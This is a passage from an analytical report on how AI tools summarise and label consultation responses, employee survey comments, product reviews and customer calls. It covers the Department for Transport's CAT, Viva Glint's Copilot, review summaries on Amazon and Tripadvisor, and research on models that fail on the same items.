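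The blind mapping score also comes from a fairly easy test, since CAT worked from themes that people had written. The evaluation cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which models mapped themes from their own unreviewed lists. Those lists were already missing themes, and the best F1 was 0.45. This is a strong reason for people to check the list before mapping begins.

In the live pilots, evaluators counted a theme as missed only if a reviewer added it. As with Consult, any mistake reviewers didn't correct counted as agreement. The department acknowledges this risk, which psychologists call anchoring, but anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the live and blind results, because the two tests used mostly different material and the department improved the models and the method for two of the four live consultations. The closest comparison comes from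 a call for ideas on national transport strategy, which supplied questions for both tests. Recall averaged about 0.75 on three questions in the blind test and 0.84 on 19 questions in the live pilot. Google advertises "up to 90% accuracy" for CAT, which is much closer to the live recall than to the blind recall.

The evaluation also compares CAT's agreement with people to their agreement with each other, using kappa, a score that corrects for chance. Overall, CAT's agreement with people was slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.52. But for eight of the ten questions, the people were paid online annotators, and for another, the comparison came from a live pilot. The only blind comparison with the department's own researchers was on the remaining question, where the researchers scored 0.77 with each other and 0.60 with CAT. That comparison covers only 50 responses, and the researchers had discussed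 the list of themes together, which would have helped them agree.

Raw agreement makes the tool look even better, because most of the possible labels are blank. *Improving car driving test booking rules* (2025), the government's response to a consultation on driving tests, reports that CAT and a human analyst agreed 98.61% of the time. But on the first open question, CAT matched each comment to an average of 2.4 of the 18 themes, so software that never marked any theme would agree with CAT on about 87% of labels.

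### Whether some groups fare worse

The department checked for demographic bias using 3,612 answers that about 1,200 people gave to three questions. It calculated CAT's mapping F1 for each answer, then used a regression to estimate how the score varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. The regression separates the effect of each characteristic from the effects of the others and from differences between the questions.

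Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Scores were 0.01 higher for disabled people than for others and 0.01 lower for people whose main language was not English, and either gap could easily be due to chance. Scores for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents were 0.03 higher than for white respondents. This difference was statistically significant but small, and it didn't appear consistently when the department analysed the questions separately or used other measures. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups, which is the opposite of what the department concluded.

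The standard errors, about 0.01 for disability and 0.02 for language, give a rough idea of what the test could have missed. By a common rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times its standard error, here about three points for disabled people and six for people with another main language. A gap of ten points would almost certainly have shown up for either group. The test provides little evidence about smaller groups, since only 11 respondents were 70 or over and seven had no formal qualifications. It also included too few people with any particular kind of disability to analyse them separately.

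A bigger limitation for someone like the woman with arthritis is that the department recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, so they were probably used to web forms. The test also doesn't show whether CAT leaves one group's concerns off the list, because it used themes that people had already identified. The human annotators and the model may also have misread some of the same slang or dialect, and the test would have counted those shared mistakes as successes.

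### Keeping rare points

Unusual points can disappear when CAT merges its lists, so it keeps a separate list of "golden insights", the department's term for themes that only a few people mention but that could matter to policy. People review these too, and CAT then searches for the responses that express them. In the live pilots, reviewers ended up with 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. Some users found the distinction unclear and asked for better guidance.

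If the woman's complaint about time limits drops out of the main themes, it could still reach officials as a golden insight. But the model still has to pick it out as relevant to policy, and every pass uses the same family of models. If those models treat time limits as a technical detail, more passes may not help much.

It is also hard to know how many rare points CAT misses. The live pilots put recall for golden insights at 0.90, but reviewers of large consultations read only a sample of responses, and the blind test didn't score rare themes separately. The department's own calculator shows the difficulty. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, it recommends reading 120 responses to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme at least once. That assumes that each theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and the department warns that the result is sensitive to this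 assumption. For rarer themes, a sample of 120 quickly becomes inadequate:

| Share of responses that mention the theme | Chance that a random sample of 120 contains no mention |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 89% |

On the first driving-test question, eight of the 18 published themes each appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Human review can therefore catch a main theme that CAT misses, but it is unlikely to catch a point that one person in a thousand makes. Reading more responses would help, but every extra 60 would take more than an hour and a half.

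CAT can still pick up less common concerns. It matched "support for vulnerable learners" to 3.8% of the comments on a proposal to let only learner drivers book their tests. Some respondents pointed out that people who have learning difficulties or struggle with computers need somebody to book for them. The government adopted the proposal but promised telephone support and a review of what extra help disabled learners might need. In its response, the government didn't say whether CAT's analysis prompted these promises. It also didn't list the golden insights separately, so people who raised rarer points can't easily tell whether CAT kept them.

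### What the confidence intervals measure

CAT gives officials a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share of responses, calculated by bootstrapping. After mapping, it has a table with a row for each response and a 1 or 0 for each theme. It draws rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new table of the same size, and then recalculates each theme's share. It does this 1,000 times and discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range shows how much the share might have varied if a different but comparable set of people had responded.

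The bootstrap resamples comments with their existing labels, right or wrong, and the model never rereads them. Suppose that 30% of 37,000 comments mention a theme, and that all the model calls wrongly find it in another 10%. CAT would report 40%, with an interval from about 39.5% to 40.5%. The true figure of 30% is far outside that interval, and a larger consultation would make the interval narrower.

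Some officials only want to know how many of the responses they received mention a theme. CAT processes all of those responses, so any error in the count comes from the labels rather than from sampling. The blind results suggest that these errors could be substantial. Taken at face value, a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71 would mean that CAT made about 27% more marks than the people did (0.90 ÷ 0.71 = 1.27). This estimate is rough because both scores are averages over responses and the people may have missed some themes.

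The Department for Transport correctly describes the intervals as a measure of sampling uncertainty, and it also gives users the evaluation results. Its internal guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view" over exact percentages. However, *Improving car driving test booking rules* gives each theme's share to a tenth of a percentage point, with no interval, though it calls the figures estimates and warns readers not to treat the consultation as a vote.

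A better check, as with Consult, would be for people to label a random sample of responses without seeing CAT's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels would show whether CAT overcounts a theme, and officials could then correct the published share or widen its interval. The department makes a formal review of the mapping optional because it thinks staff time is better spent on the theme list and on interpreting the results. That makes sense if the percentages are only a rough guide, but less sense once they are published to a decimal place.

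### Readers from outside

Shuffling the responses reduces the influence of their order, voting removes many random slips, and human review catches most missing main themes. All three improve on a single model call, but they do little about a misreading that all the calls share, unless it affects the theme list in a way that a reviewer notices.

Adding another supplier's model to the vote might help, to the extent that it makes mistakes on different comments. But the department had to rewrite and retest its prompts, the written instructions to the model, whenever it changed or upgraded models during development, and small changes in wording affected the results. A second supplier would therefore mean maintaining a second set of prompts. Using one family takes less work, but a fault in a Gemini upgrade could affect all the votes at once.

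Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport, has kept people more involved in its own trials. According to TfL's *AI Public Disclosure Statement*, its analysts define the categories and AI tools only sort responses into them, alongside the usual human analysis. TfL can therefore check the software against the human results, and a theme can't disappear just because a model failed to suggest it. But TfL still pays for the human analysis, and its analysts can miss things too.

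Some errors happen before any person or model reads a response. The campaign group We Own It persuaded 6,131 people to respond to DfT's 2025 consultation on the railways, then discovered from the government's published response that 6,120 of those submissions were missing. Local Transport Today's *DfT ‘lost’ 73% of the GBR consultation responses* (2026) reports that the department blamed a spam filter. CAT wasn't at fault, and officials had used it on that consultation only to cross-check themes they had found by hand. But rereading the responses could not have revealed the loss, because the missing ones weren't in the data. We Own It noticed because it knew roughly how many people had responded. The department corrected the figures after the group contacted it, and a minister said in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) that the department was reviewing its email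 filter logs for all open consultations.

A person who responds alone has less information, but knows what they meant. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a product that records group discussions and analyses them while the participants are still in the room, so that they can challenge its interpretation. Written consultations could offer a similar check, but many people wouldn't use it, and those who found the original form difficult might be among the least likely to do so.

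## Viva Glint and the reading of employee comments

When the Department for Transport changes models, its own staff rewrite and retest the prompts. Employers that use Viva Glint for staff surveys leave that work to Microsoft, so one change can alter many employers' reports at once. Many of these employers also ask the same questions. Microsoft found that over half of its Glint customers put the same ten items in their surveys in a single year, out of more than 200 used across all customers.

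### What a manager sees

Microsoft's *Use Viva Glint's Comments report* describes a main screen that shows how many comments came in, how many were positive, neutral or negative, and which topics came up most. Each topic appears as a bubble, sized by its number of comments and coloured from blue (positive) through grey to red (negative). A manager can click on a bubble to read its comments. The software also picks out "prescriptive" comments, which make a specific suggestion, and "representative" ones. Microsoft tells managers that reading a few representative comments is enough to get a sense of the whole.

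In Viva Glint, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, answers typed questions about employee comments. If a manager asks what employees want leaders to do about communication, Copilot summarizes the actions they asked for. Each summary covers up to ten topics and draws on at most 8,000 comments. In a survey with 40,000 comments, Copilot would read about one in five. If ten employees each mentioned time limits in one comment, the chance that Copilot would read none of those comments is roughly 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With five such comments, it is 33%.

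Microsoft keeps each topic's share of the sample equal to its share of all comments, but does not do this for demographic groups. The topic labels therefore affect which comments Copilot reads as well as the size of the bubbles.

To protect employees' identities, Viva Glint by default shows comments only when at least ten people have responded, and ratings only when at least five have. Employers can change both minimums. Copilot's summaries also leave out any topic raised by fewer people than the comment minimum. Under the default, a summary would omit a complaint about time limits shared by nine employees, even in a company of thousands. The rule has a good purpose, since the woman with arthritis may not want her manager to guess who wrote about painful hands. But it also removes small groups' concerns from the summary at every employer that keeps the default.

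A summary can also include people the manager didn't ask about. If a manager asks what male employees wrote but doesn't have access to gender data, Copilot summarizes everyone's comments. It lists the filters it has applied, so an attentive manager could notice the difference.

In early 2024, the preview version of Copilot in Viva Glint summarized only English comments, according to *Microsoft Copilot in Viva Glint* (CKalafut, 2024). Copilot now works in more than 60 languages, but Microsoft states that the tool can't detect potential biases between comments in different languages. If it treated complaints in one language as milder than equivalent complaints in another, the employer would have to discover this itself.

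Microsoft's published answer to a question about bias and performance metrics describes stress tests for hate speech, incitement to violence and misinformation, but gives no figure for how often Copilot misreads a comment or omits a concern. A prospective user can learn more from the British government's F1 scores, despite their weaknesses.

### Which model reads the comments

The preview used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft's current entry, GPT-4.0, seems to be out of date. In November 2025, the product's newsletter, *News to Know* (amywheater, 2025), told customers that Microsoft had moved Copilot to "newer GPT models" in July. It warned that the same question might now get a different answer, but didn't name the models. An employer that ran a survey in September would have learned about the change two months later.

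Microsoft promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that require action from an administrator, but a new model usually doesn't require any. *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025) advises customers against doing a new risk assessment for general Copilot model updates, because the updates don't affect security, privacy or the handling of data. That is a reasonable argument about privacy, but it doesn't address whether this year's summaries are comparable with last year's, which matters more to an employer that uses them to track complaints.

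Microsoft has been more specific about another product. itelio's *Copilot extensibility* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft names GPT-5.2 as the new model for a type of Copilot agent and advises customers to check that their important workflows still work. With similar notices for Viva Glint, survey analysts would at least know when to look for a break in their figures.

The notices also have to reach the people who interpret the survey results. Microsoft posts the notices on an administration site that many survey staff can't open. The November 2026 edition of Microsoft's *News to Know* suggests that these staff ask their IT administrator for a weekly email digest. Without the notices, the person who explains a trend to the board may not know that the software changed during the period it covers.

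### Five new topics at once

On 8 July 2026 Microsoft announced that Copilot would start assigning topics to comments. Older language-processing software had been doing this, even for customers that used Copilot to write summaries. Microsoft's notice, *Viva Glint* (2026), also listed five additions to the standard topics: psychological safety, artificial intelligence, privacy and data use, hybrid work, and ethics. Microsoft planned to make the change worldwide in late July, then postponed it to late August and early September. By 10 September its public roadmap listed the change as launched.

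Microsoft originally planned a feature that would have made employers' reports less alike. In June, it promised in *News to Know* (2026) that Copilot would find "dynamic topics" in each customer's own comments and track them over time. The company later renamed the roadmap entry and removed the customer-specific topics from the description. Customers got a better way of sorting comments by topic, but they still share the same list of topics.

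Employers had little control over the timing. Copilot in Viva Glint has been on by default since March 2026, and the same switch controls the new topic assignment. An employer that wants to keep the older software for comparison must also give up Copilot's summaries. Microsoft advised customers to assess how the new topics would affect their reporting.

A more accurate tool can still produce a misleading trend. The share of comments that software files under a topic equals the true share times recall, divided by precision. In the invented example below, employees write about each topic equally often in spring and autumn, but the employer's software changes in between.

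| Topic | True share in both surveys | Old software: recall, precision | Spring report | New software: recall, precision | Autumn report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 6% | 0.60, 0.75 | 4.8% | 0.90, 0.90 | 6.0% |
| Pay | 6% | 0.80, 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.90, 0.90 | 6.0% |
| Artificial intelligence | 3% | No such topic | None | 0.90, 0.90 | 3.0% |

Complaints about workload appear to rise by a quarter, complaints about pay appear to fall by more than a third, and AI seems to be a new concern. All three autumn figures are correct, but none of these changes happened. If the share of comments about workload had really fallen from 6% to 5%, the report would still have shown a rise from 4.8% to 5%.

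If the two versions perform similarly at other companies, those companies will see the same false changes in the same season. Their personnel directors might compare results and conclude that worries about AI had spread through the economy over the summer. Such worries may well have grown too, which makes the false part of the trend harder to spot. Averaging more reports would not remove this error.

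New topics can also make an old concern disappear. Suppose twelve people in a department complain about keystroke-monitoring software, and the old system files all twelve comments under "technology". Copilot moves seven of them to "privacy and data use" and leaves five where they were. If nobody else in the department mentions either topic, both are now below the minimum of ten and neither appears in the summary. Copilot also covers only ten topics, so a new topic in third place pushes the old number ten off the list.

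Relabelling earlier comments would prevent most of the false trends. Glint used to do this, according to its *Narrative Intelligence Best Practices and FAQs* (2017, updated 2021). The list then had about 100 topics, and whenever Glint improved its software, it ran the new version on all previous comments to keep trends consistent. Microsoft describes the 2026 change as applying to new comments and doesn't mention relabelling old ones.

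Employers can check for a break themselves. Since June 2026 they have been able to export comments with their assigned topics, so an analyst could hand-label a sample from before and after the change and compare the results. Checking ratings is quicker because no model has to interpret them. If complaints about workload jump but the average score for workload stays the same, the software is a likely cause.

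Microsoft could do a better test by comparing trends among customers that use Copilot with trends among those that have switched it off and still use the older software. It could also run both versions on the same comments and publish the difference for each topic. Microsoft says only that the new version is markedly more accurate.

### How much a change of model can matter

A study from Amazon gives some idea of how differently models judge the same material, although its models are all old now. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured Textual Data*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) took more than 13,000 answers to a survey question asking employees for one thing they wanted senior leaders to know, and divided the answers into 70 groups by line of business. One of Anthropic's Claude models then summarized each group in three themes, each with a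 name, a short description and a quotation from one employee.

People and five models then rated from 1 to 3 how well the three parts of each theme fitted together. The models were Claude 2.1, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon's Titan Express and Nova Pro, and Meta's Llama 3.3.

| Raters compared | Same rating | Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| People with each of the five models | 76–79% | 0.34–0.44 |
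| Claude 2.1 with Titan Express | 91% | 0.70 |
| Claude 2.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0.35 |
| The other eight pairs of models | 74–87% | 0.32–0.57 |

On average, two models gave the same rating 82% of the time, somewhat more often than a model agreed with human readers (78%). One thing the models shared was leniency. Bedemariam and colleagues found cases where a model rated a theme as completely consistent even though people had noticed that the quotation didn't fit or the description was incomplete.

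The two Claude models agreed with each other much less than Claude 2.1 agreed with Amazon's Titan Express. Replacing one Claude model with the other would have changed a quarter of the ratings, even though both come from the same developer. An update like Microsoft's in July 2025 could therefore matter as much as a change of supplier, though rating a finished theme is a different task from labelling comments.

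The study doesn't show how well the summaries represented the employees. Raters judged the themes without checking them against the 13,000 comments, so a summary that left out a serious grievance could still get full marks. The comparison also doesn't include a pair of human raters, so it is hard to say whether 78% is poor or about what two people would achieve.

### Other suppliers

Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, doesn't use a shared topic list in its survey product, Peakon. According to *Concept*, Workday's guide to the feature, the company's own software groups each employer's comments by meaning after every survey. An LLM then writes a title and summary for each group. Workday can't add a topic to every customer's report as Microsoft did, but a change to the grouping software or the LLM could still affect every report at once.

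This method can also make trends hard to track, because the software forms new groups in each survey and last year's may not match this year's. Workday sorts the groups into broader themes, such as "workload", that employers can follow over time. Workday's *Setup Considerations* explains that employers can also generate topics for surveys they ran before they had the feature.

Small groups' concerns can be overlooked here too. A topic needs at least five comments in a survey with fewer than 1,500, at least ten in a survey with up to 4,999, and at least 20 in a larger one. In a survey with 6,000 comments, 19 complaints about time limits could not form a separate topic. They might be placed in a larger group about the survey website, much as the woman's complaint was placed under "technical problems". But Peakon highlights parts of the workforce where a topic is unusually common, which can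 reveal a local problem.

Workday's description doesn't name the LLM or its developer. An employer that wanted a different model from Viva Glint's could learn that Perceptyx also relies on OpenAI, but couldn't tell from this guide whether Peakon does.

An older version of Quantum Workplace's survey product sorts comments into 34 themes, an even shorter list than Glint's. The company chose the themes that employees mentioned most often. The software is a neural network trained only for this task, so organizations can share a fixed view of what employees care about without using an LLM. Glint's customers also shared a topic list and the software that applied it long before Copilot. For them, the fair comparison is between the new shared software and the old, and the new software may well misfile fewer people's comments.

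### Comments that nobody used to read

Many employers did not read employee comments thoroughly before they used AI. In *An update on Copilot in Viva Glint*, Hao Liu (2025), the product's manager, quotes a large customer that "could not perform thorough comment analysis before" and can now study groups of employees it previously couldn't. Microsoft's newsletter also reports that Docusign, a software company, received more than 3,000 comments in a survey of one department. Docusign estimates that analyzing them by hand would have taken about 60 hours. With Copilot, the analysis took five hours, and leaders had the main findings within 24 hours of the survey's close.

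Microsoft chose to publish these success stories, and neither includes a check for missed concerns. Still, a summary that captures most of what 3,000 people wrote is more useful to them than a spreadsheet that nobody opens. Docusign used Google's Gemini alongside Copilot, so it had models from two developers for the same set of comments, but it didn't report whether the models found different things.

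Reading comments faster helps employees only if somebody acts on them. Microsoft's research found that nearly four in five employees thought giving feedback was worth their time, but only half of those who said their manager had taken no action thought so. This is a correlation, and people who are unhappy at work may be more likely to say both that feedback is pointless and that their manager ignores it.

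A randomized experiment could give better evidence on whether employees feel heard. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose one with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm. They would assign each consultant to no structured way of giving feedback, surveys with a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. They would track performance ratings for three to six months, count the suggestions the firm carried out, and measure well-being. They expect that AI might collect useful ideas more efficiently but weaken the sense that a person is listening.

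The paper, which a management conference accepted for presentation in October 2026, is a research proposal and has no results on how AI affects performance or feeling heard. The AI group would have a different listener from the coached group, and a conversation instead of a survey. If its members felt less heard, either difference could be the reason.

Microsoft is testing a similar interviewer with some customers. Since late September 2026, employers have also been able to let staff use Copilot to rewrite their survey comments, partly to disguise recognizable writing styles. The feature is off by default. It could make a survey easier for someone who finds typing painful, since she could enter a few words and let Copilot write the sentences. But if the rewritten comment mentions only a website that logs people out and omits the pain in her hands, even a perfect reader would file it under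 "technical problems".

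## Customer reviews and calls

People write product reviews mostly for other customers. Many shops and travel sites now put an AI summary above the reviews, so a single misreading can reach everyone who opens the page. Companies also use software to transcribe and score phone calls. One wrong word in the transcript can change the result, and that error occurs before any model interprets the complaint.

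### How Amazon produces "Customers say"

On Amazon, the review summary is a short paragraph that begins "Customers say". Below it are product features, such as picture quality, each marked with a green tick for positive comments, an orange minus sign for negative ones or in grey for neutral ones. *Going beyond AI assistants*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains how the company makes these summaries from more than 200 million reviews and ratings a year. Conventional machine-learning software extracts keywords and scores sentiment, and a small language model writes the text. Amazon runs these steps in batches, stores the results and updates them as new reviews arrive.

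Because of this division of labour, a better language model wouldn't fix every mistake. If the sentiment software misreads "I can't fault the buttons" as a complaint, the page may show an orange minus sign for a fault that nobody reported, whichever model writes the paragraph.

There is little public evidence on how many review sites share a model. The AWS post doesn't name the model that writes Amazon's summaries, and Tripadvisor describes its own only as using "large language models and natural language processing". A company that builds its own review tool can choose its model. For example, an AWS sample design for analysing video-game reviews uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through a service that also offers other developers' models. Companies that buy finished products have less choice. Zendesk, for instance, moved all its AI customers to GPT-4o at once.

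### How often a summary changes the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the sentiment of what they summarize. Six models, all small or old by current standards, summarized 1,000 long Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average, and in about 22% for the product reviews alone.

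The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives the direction of the changes for four of the models. These are the results for product reviews:

| Model | Summary more positive than the review | Summary more negative than the review | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
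| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 14.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 34.5% |

Three of the models made reviews sound better about as often as they made them sound worse. Phi-3-mini mostly turned praise into neutral summaries. For all four models, most changes turned an opinion neutral. The similar totals for the first three models don't show that they changed the same reviews.

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings on 92% of the 500 reviews they checked. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that a model judging other models may miss mistakes it shares with them, which would make the true rate of changes higher. The same reviewer objected that the study had no summaries by people for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarize text on this scale, so what matters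 is whether the errors are acceptable. For Amazon, a fairer comparison might be with a shopper who reads only the first few reviews.

### What readers do next

Alessa and colleagues then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read a model's summary said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original review. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The university describes them as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

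The experiment used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The four models in the table produced such summaries for about 4% of product reviews. The result therefore shows how much harm a badly wrong summary can do, but provides little evidence about the effect of a typical one.

A larger experiment used summaries more like those shoppers see. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote Amazon's summaries for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, into positive and negative versions covering the same features. The 278 participants, all in the United States, rated each product after seeing the seller's description, again after seeing either the summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The table shows how far the summary moved their opinion in its own direction on a five-point scale,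 calculated from the study's regression for a person with an average earlier rating.

| Summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because people who already liked the product from the seller's description had little room to like it more. The order of the summary and reviews also made a big difference, and Amazon puts "Customers say" at the top of the review section. Reviews could still overturn a first impression, and when the two conflicted, participants moved further towards the reviews. But the experiment showed everybody the reviews, while a real shopper can stop at the summary. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more, so shoppers may not realize how much they rely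 on the summary.

### One hotel, two summaries

Summaries that combine many reviews seem to lean towards praise. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared Tripadvisor's summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, and the summaries made hotels look more alike than the reviews did.

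The scoring method may explain part of the gap. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that adds up scores for emotive words, so a text that lists many pleasant features can score close to the maximum. If 87 guests write reviews that score 0.95 and 13 write reviews that score −0.9, the average is 0.71. A summary that describes the hotel as mostly excellent, with a few complaints about noise, could still score 0.94 without saying anything false. The summary would be poor only if the 13 guests had reported something more serious than noise.

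In a 2026 investigation, the British consumer organization Which? found hotels whose AI review summaries differed between Tripadvisor and Google. Tripadvisor's summary called cleanliness at a resort in Cape Verde "spotless", although 14 of the 32 one- and two-star reviews posted between December 2025 and April 2026 said that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill with a form of food poisoning. Google's summary of the same resort warned of "potential for illness". A traveller who checked both sites would have seen the warning, which is the benefit one would hope for when companies use different models. However, the two companies also draw on different reviews and give their software different rules, so the difference between the summaries may not come from the models themselves.

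Tripadvisor told Pasola, who wrote up the investigation for the organization's travel magazine, that its summaries highlight what reviewers mention most. The summaries may therefore omit serious but rare problems. Other companies use different rules, according to the travel trade publication PhocusWire. GetYourGuide, which sells tours, always includes the most common criticism, and Google doesn't produce a summary on Maps if it can't find a consistent theme. Two sites that use the same model could therefore treat a food-poisoning outbreak differently if their rules differ. The outbreak could also go unmentioned on sites with different models if they all ask for the most common themes.

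Tripadvisor rejects the premise of the Which? investigation. It points out that users can click through to the reviews and says it automatically removes summaries from listings where travellers warn of incidents such as deaths or sexual assault. Which? chose striking cases, so its findings don't show how often summaries omit serious problems.

### When the software mishears a caller

Call-scoring software first transcribes the recording with a speech recognizer. A model then labels the topic and scores the caller's sentiment. The software averages the scores by topic, week or member of staff and shows the manager the results on a dashboard.

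Suppose the woman with arthritis phones the online shop and says, "I can't finish the form before it logs me out." The recognizer transcribes "can't" as "can". Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Here it is one in ten, the same as if the recognizer had written "a form" instead of "the form". But with "can", the sentence describes a form that works. A sentiment model might score it as neutral, which would be correct for the text it received.

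When transcription software makes more errors with some accents, callers with those accents can seem more satisfied than they are. In an invented example, 30% of callers complain, whatever their accent. Transcription errors hide one in ten complaints from callers with one accent and three in ten from callers with another. The dashboard then shows complaint rates of 27% and 21%, so the second group seems happier only because more of its complaints were missed. A misheard word can also make a polite caller seem angry and lower the score of the employee who took the call.

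If a bank and a shop use the same speech recognizer, both may get the wrong transcript for the same caller, and their sentiment models would start from the same mistake even if the models are different. Someone would have to listen to a sample of recordings to find such errors, because checking the scores against the transcripts wouldn't reveal them. The sample would need enough callers from each accent group to compare error rates between groups.

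### Lost customers as a warning

Unlike a ministry, a shop has a commercial reason to look for such mistakes. If it removes the time limit that logs out slow typists, it may win customers from rivals that filed the same complaint under "technical problems". It also has evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation, such as abandoned orders, returns and cancelled accounts. If a summary describes customers as happy with the checkout while more of them abandon their orders, somebody will probably investigate.

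Sales are a less reliable check on review summaries, because a misleading summary can increase them. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform. Two groups of about 22,000 people each saw summaries labelled as AI-generated. One group's summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, and the other's listed only strengths. The balanced summaries led to more dealer appointments (2,164 against 1,768) but fewer purchases (38 against 87). A platform that judged its summaries by purchases alone would drop the weaknesses. The purchase figures don't show how many buyers later regretted their choice.

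Dishonest sellers may also benefit from AI summaries. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* reports that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight, and that this may improve the sales ranks of sellers who manipulate reviews. Disappointed buyers can counter fake reviews with their own, but summaries may lead them to write less. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, in *The Effect of Review Summary*, compared hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia and found that guests wrote fewer and shorter reviews on Tripadvisor after it introduced summaries.

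Small groups of customers can leave without anyone noticing. Suppose a shop receives 50,000 orders a month, and one customer in 500 struggles with the time limit. If half of them give up, the shop loses 50 orders, but a monthly total of 50,000 typically varies by more than 200 through chance alone. Even if the shop noticed the loss, it would probably look for the reason in the same complaint summaries that had left out the problem.

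Competition also works only if some rival understands the complaint. Five similar shops might all use software that files it under "technical problems". If 20 frustrated customers left each shop every month and tried one of the others, each shop would lose 20 customers and gain about 20. Sales would stay level, and no shop would learn that fixing the form would bring in business. A shop whose model recognized the problem could fix the form and keep the customers who arrived.

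Some customers cannot switch companies. A household with only one water supplier will keep paying its bills however badly the company misreads customers' calls, so the company won't see the mistake in its income. A regulator might notice the mistake if enough people complain to it and its own software doesn't also misclassify their complaints as "technical problems".

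## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

A regulator's software is more likely to misfile the same complaint as a water company's if their models often make mistakes on the same text. Most researchers who measure this overlap use exam questions, which have a correct answer to check against, so their results apply only loosely to comments.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components, such as training data, also make the same mistakes. In one experiment, three simple models used American census records to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each learned from its own sample of the same population. Error rates were almost identical in both versions, but the models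 that shared a sample were generally wrong about the same people more often.

Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models built on a common foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the foundation model had learned from a much wider range of images, which kept the models built on it from picking up the quirks of one dataset. A shared model may therefore reduce shared failures when everyone would otherwise train on the same narrow data.

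### Three commercial services read the same reviews

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial services, using an audit that gave the same material to competing services every year from 2020 to 2022. The sentiment services, from Google, Amazon and Baidu, sorted the reviews in four datasets into two classes. The "by chance" column below is the product of the three error rates, which is how often all three services would misclassify the same review if their errors were independent. The last column is the observed rate divided by the best service's error rate.

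| Reviews | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, by chance | All three wrong, observed | Share of the best service's errors that both others repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 50% |
| Yelp | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% | 49% |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 32% |
| Waimai | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 59% |

On the Shop reviews, all three services failed together about 43 times as often as expected by chance. When the best service misread a review, both of the others misread it too half the time. The overlap was smallest on IMDB, but one service there was wrong almost half the time. A service with nearly random answers will, by luck, get right many reviews that the others misread.

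Upgrades did little to reduce the number of errors that all the services shared. Amazon's service became more accurate on the Waimai reviews between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that all three services misread did not change. Amazon's corrected 78 reviews that both rivals had misread and began to misread 78 others that both rivals had misread. Across all the tasks, which also included speech and images, only about 10% of a service's improvement came from items that both rivals had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have corrected.

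Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two dermatologists in judging 656 photographs of skin lesions. The doctors' results coincided even more than the models' did. But the models' rate of shared failure was 8.2 percentage points above chance for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the doctors' rate did not vary significantly with skin colour. So software could reduce shared errors overall and still concentrate them on one group. Two doctors are a very small sample, however.

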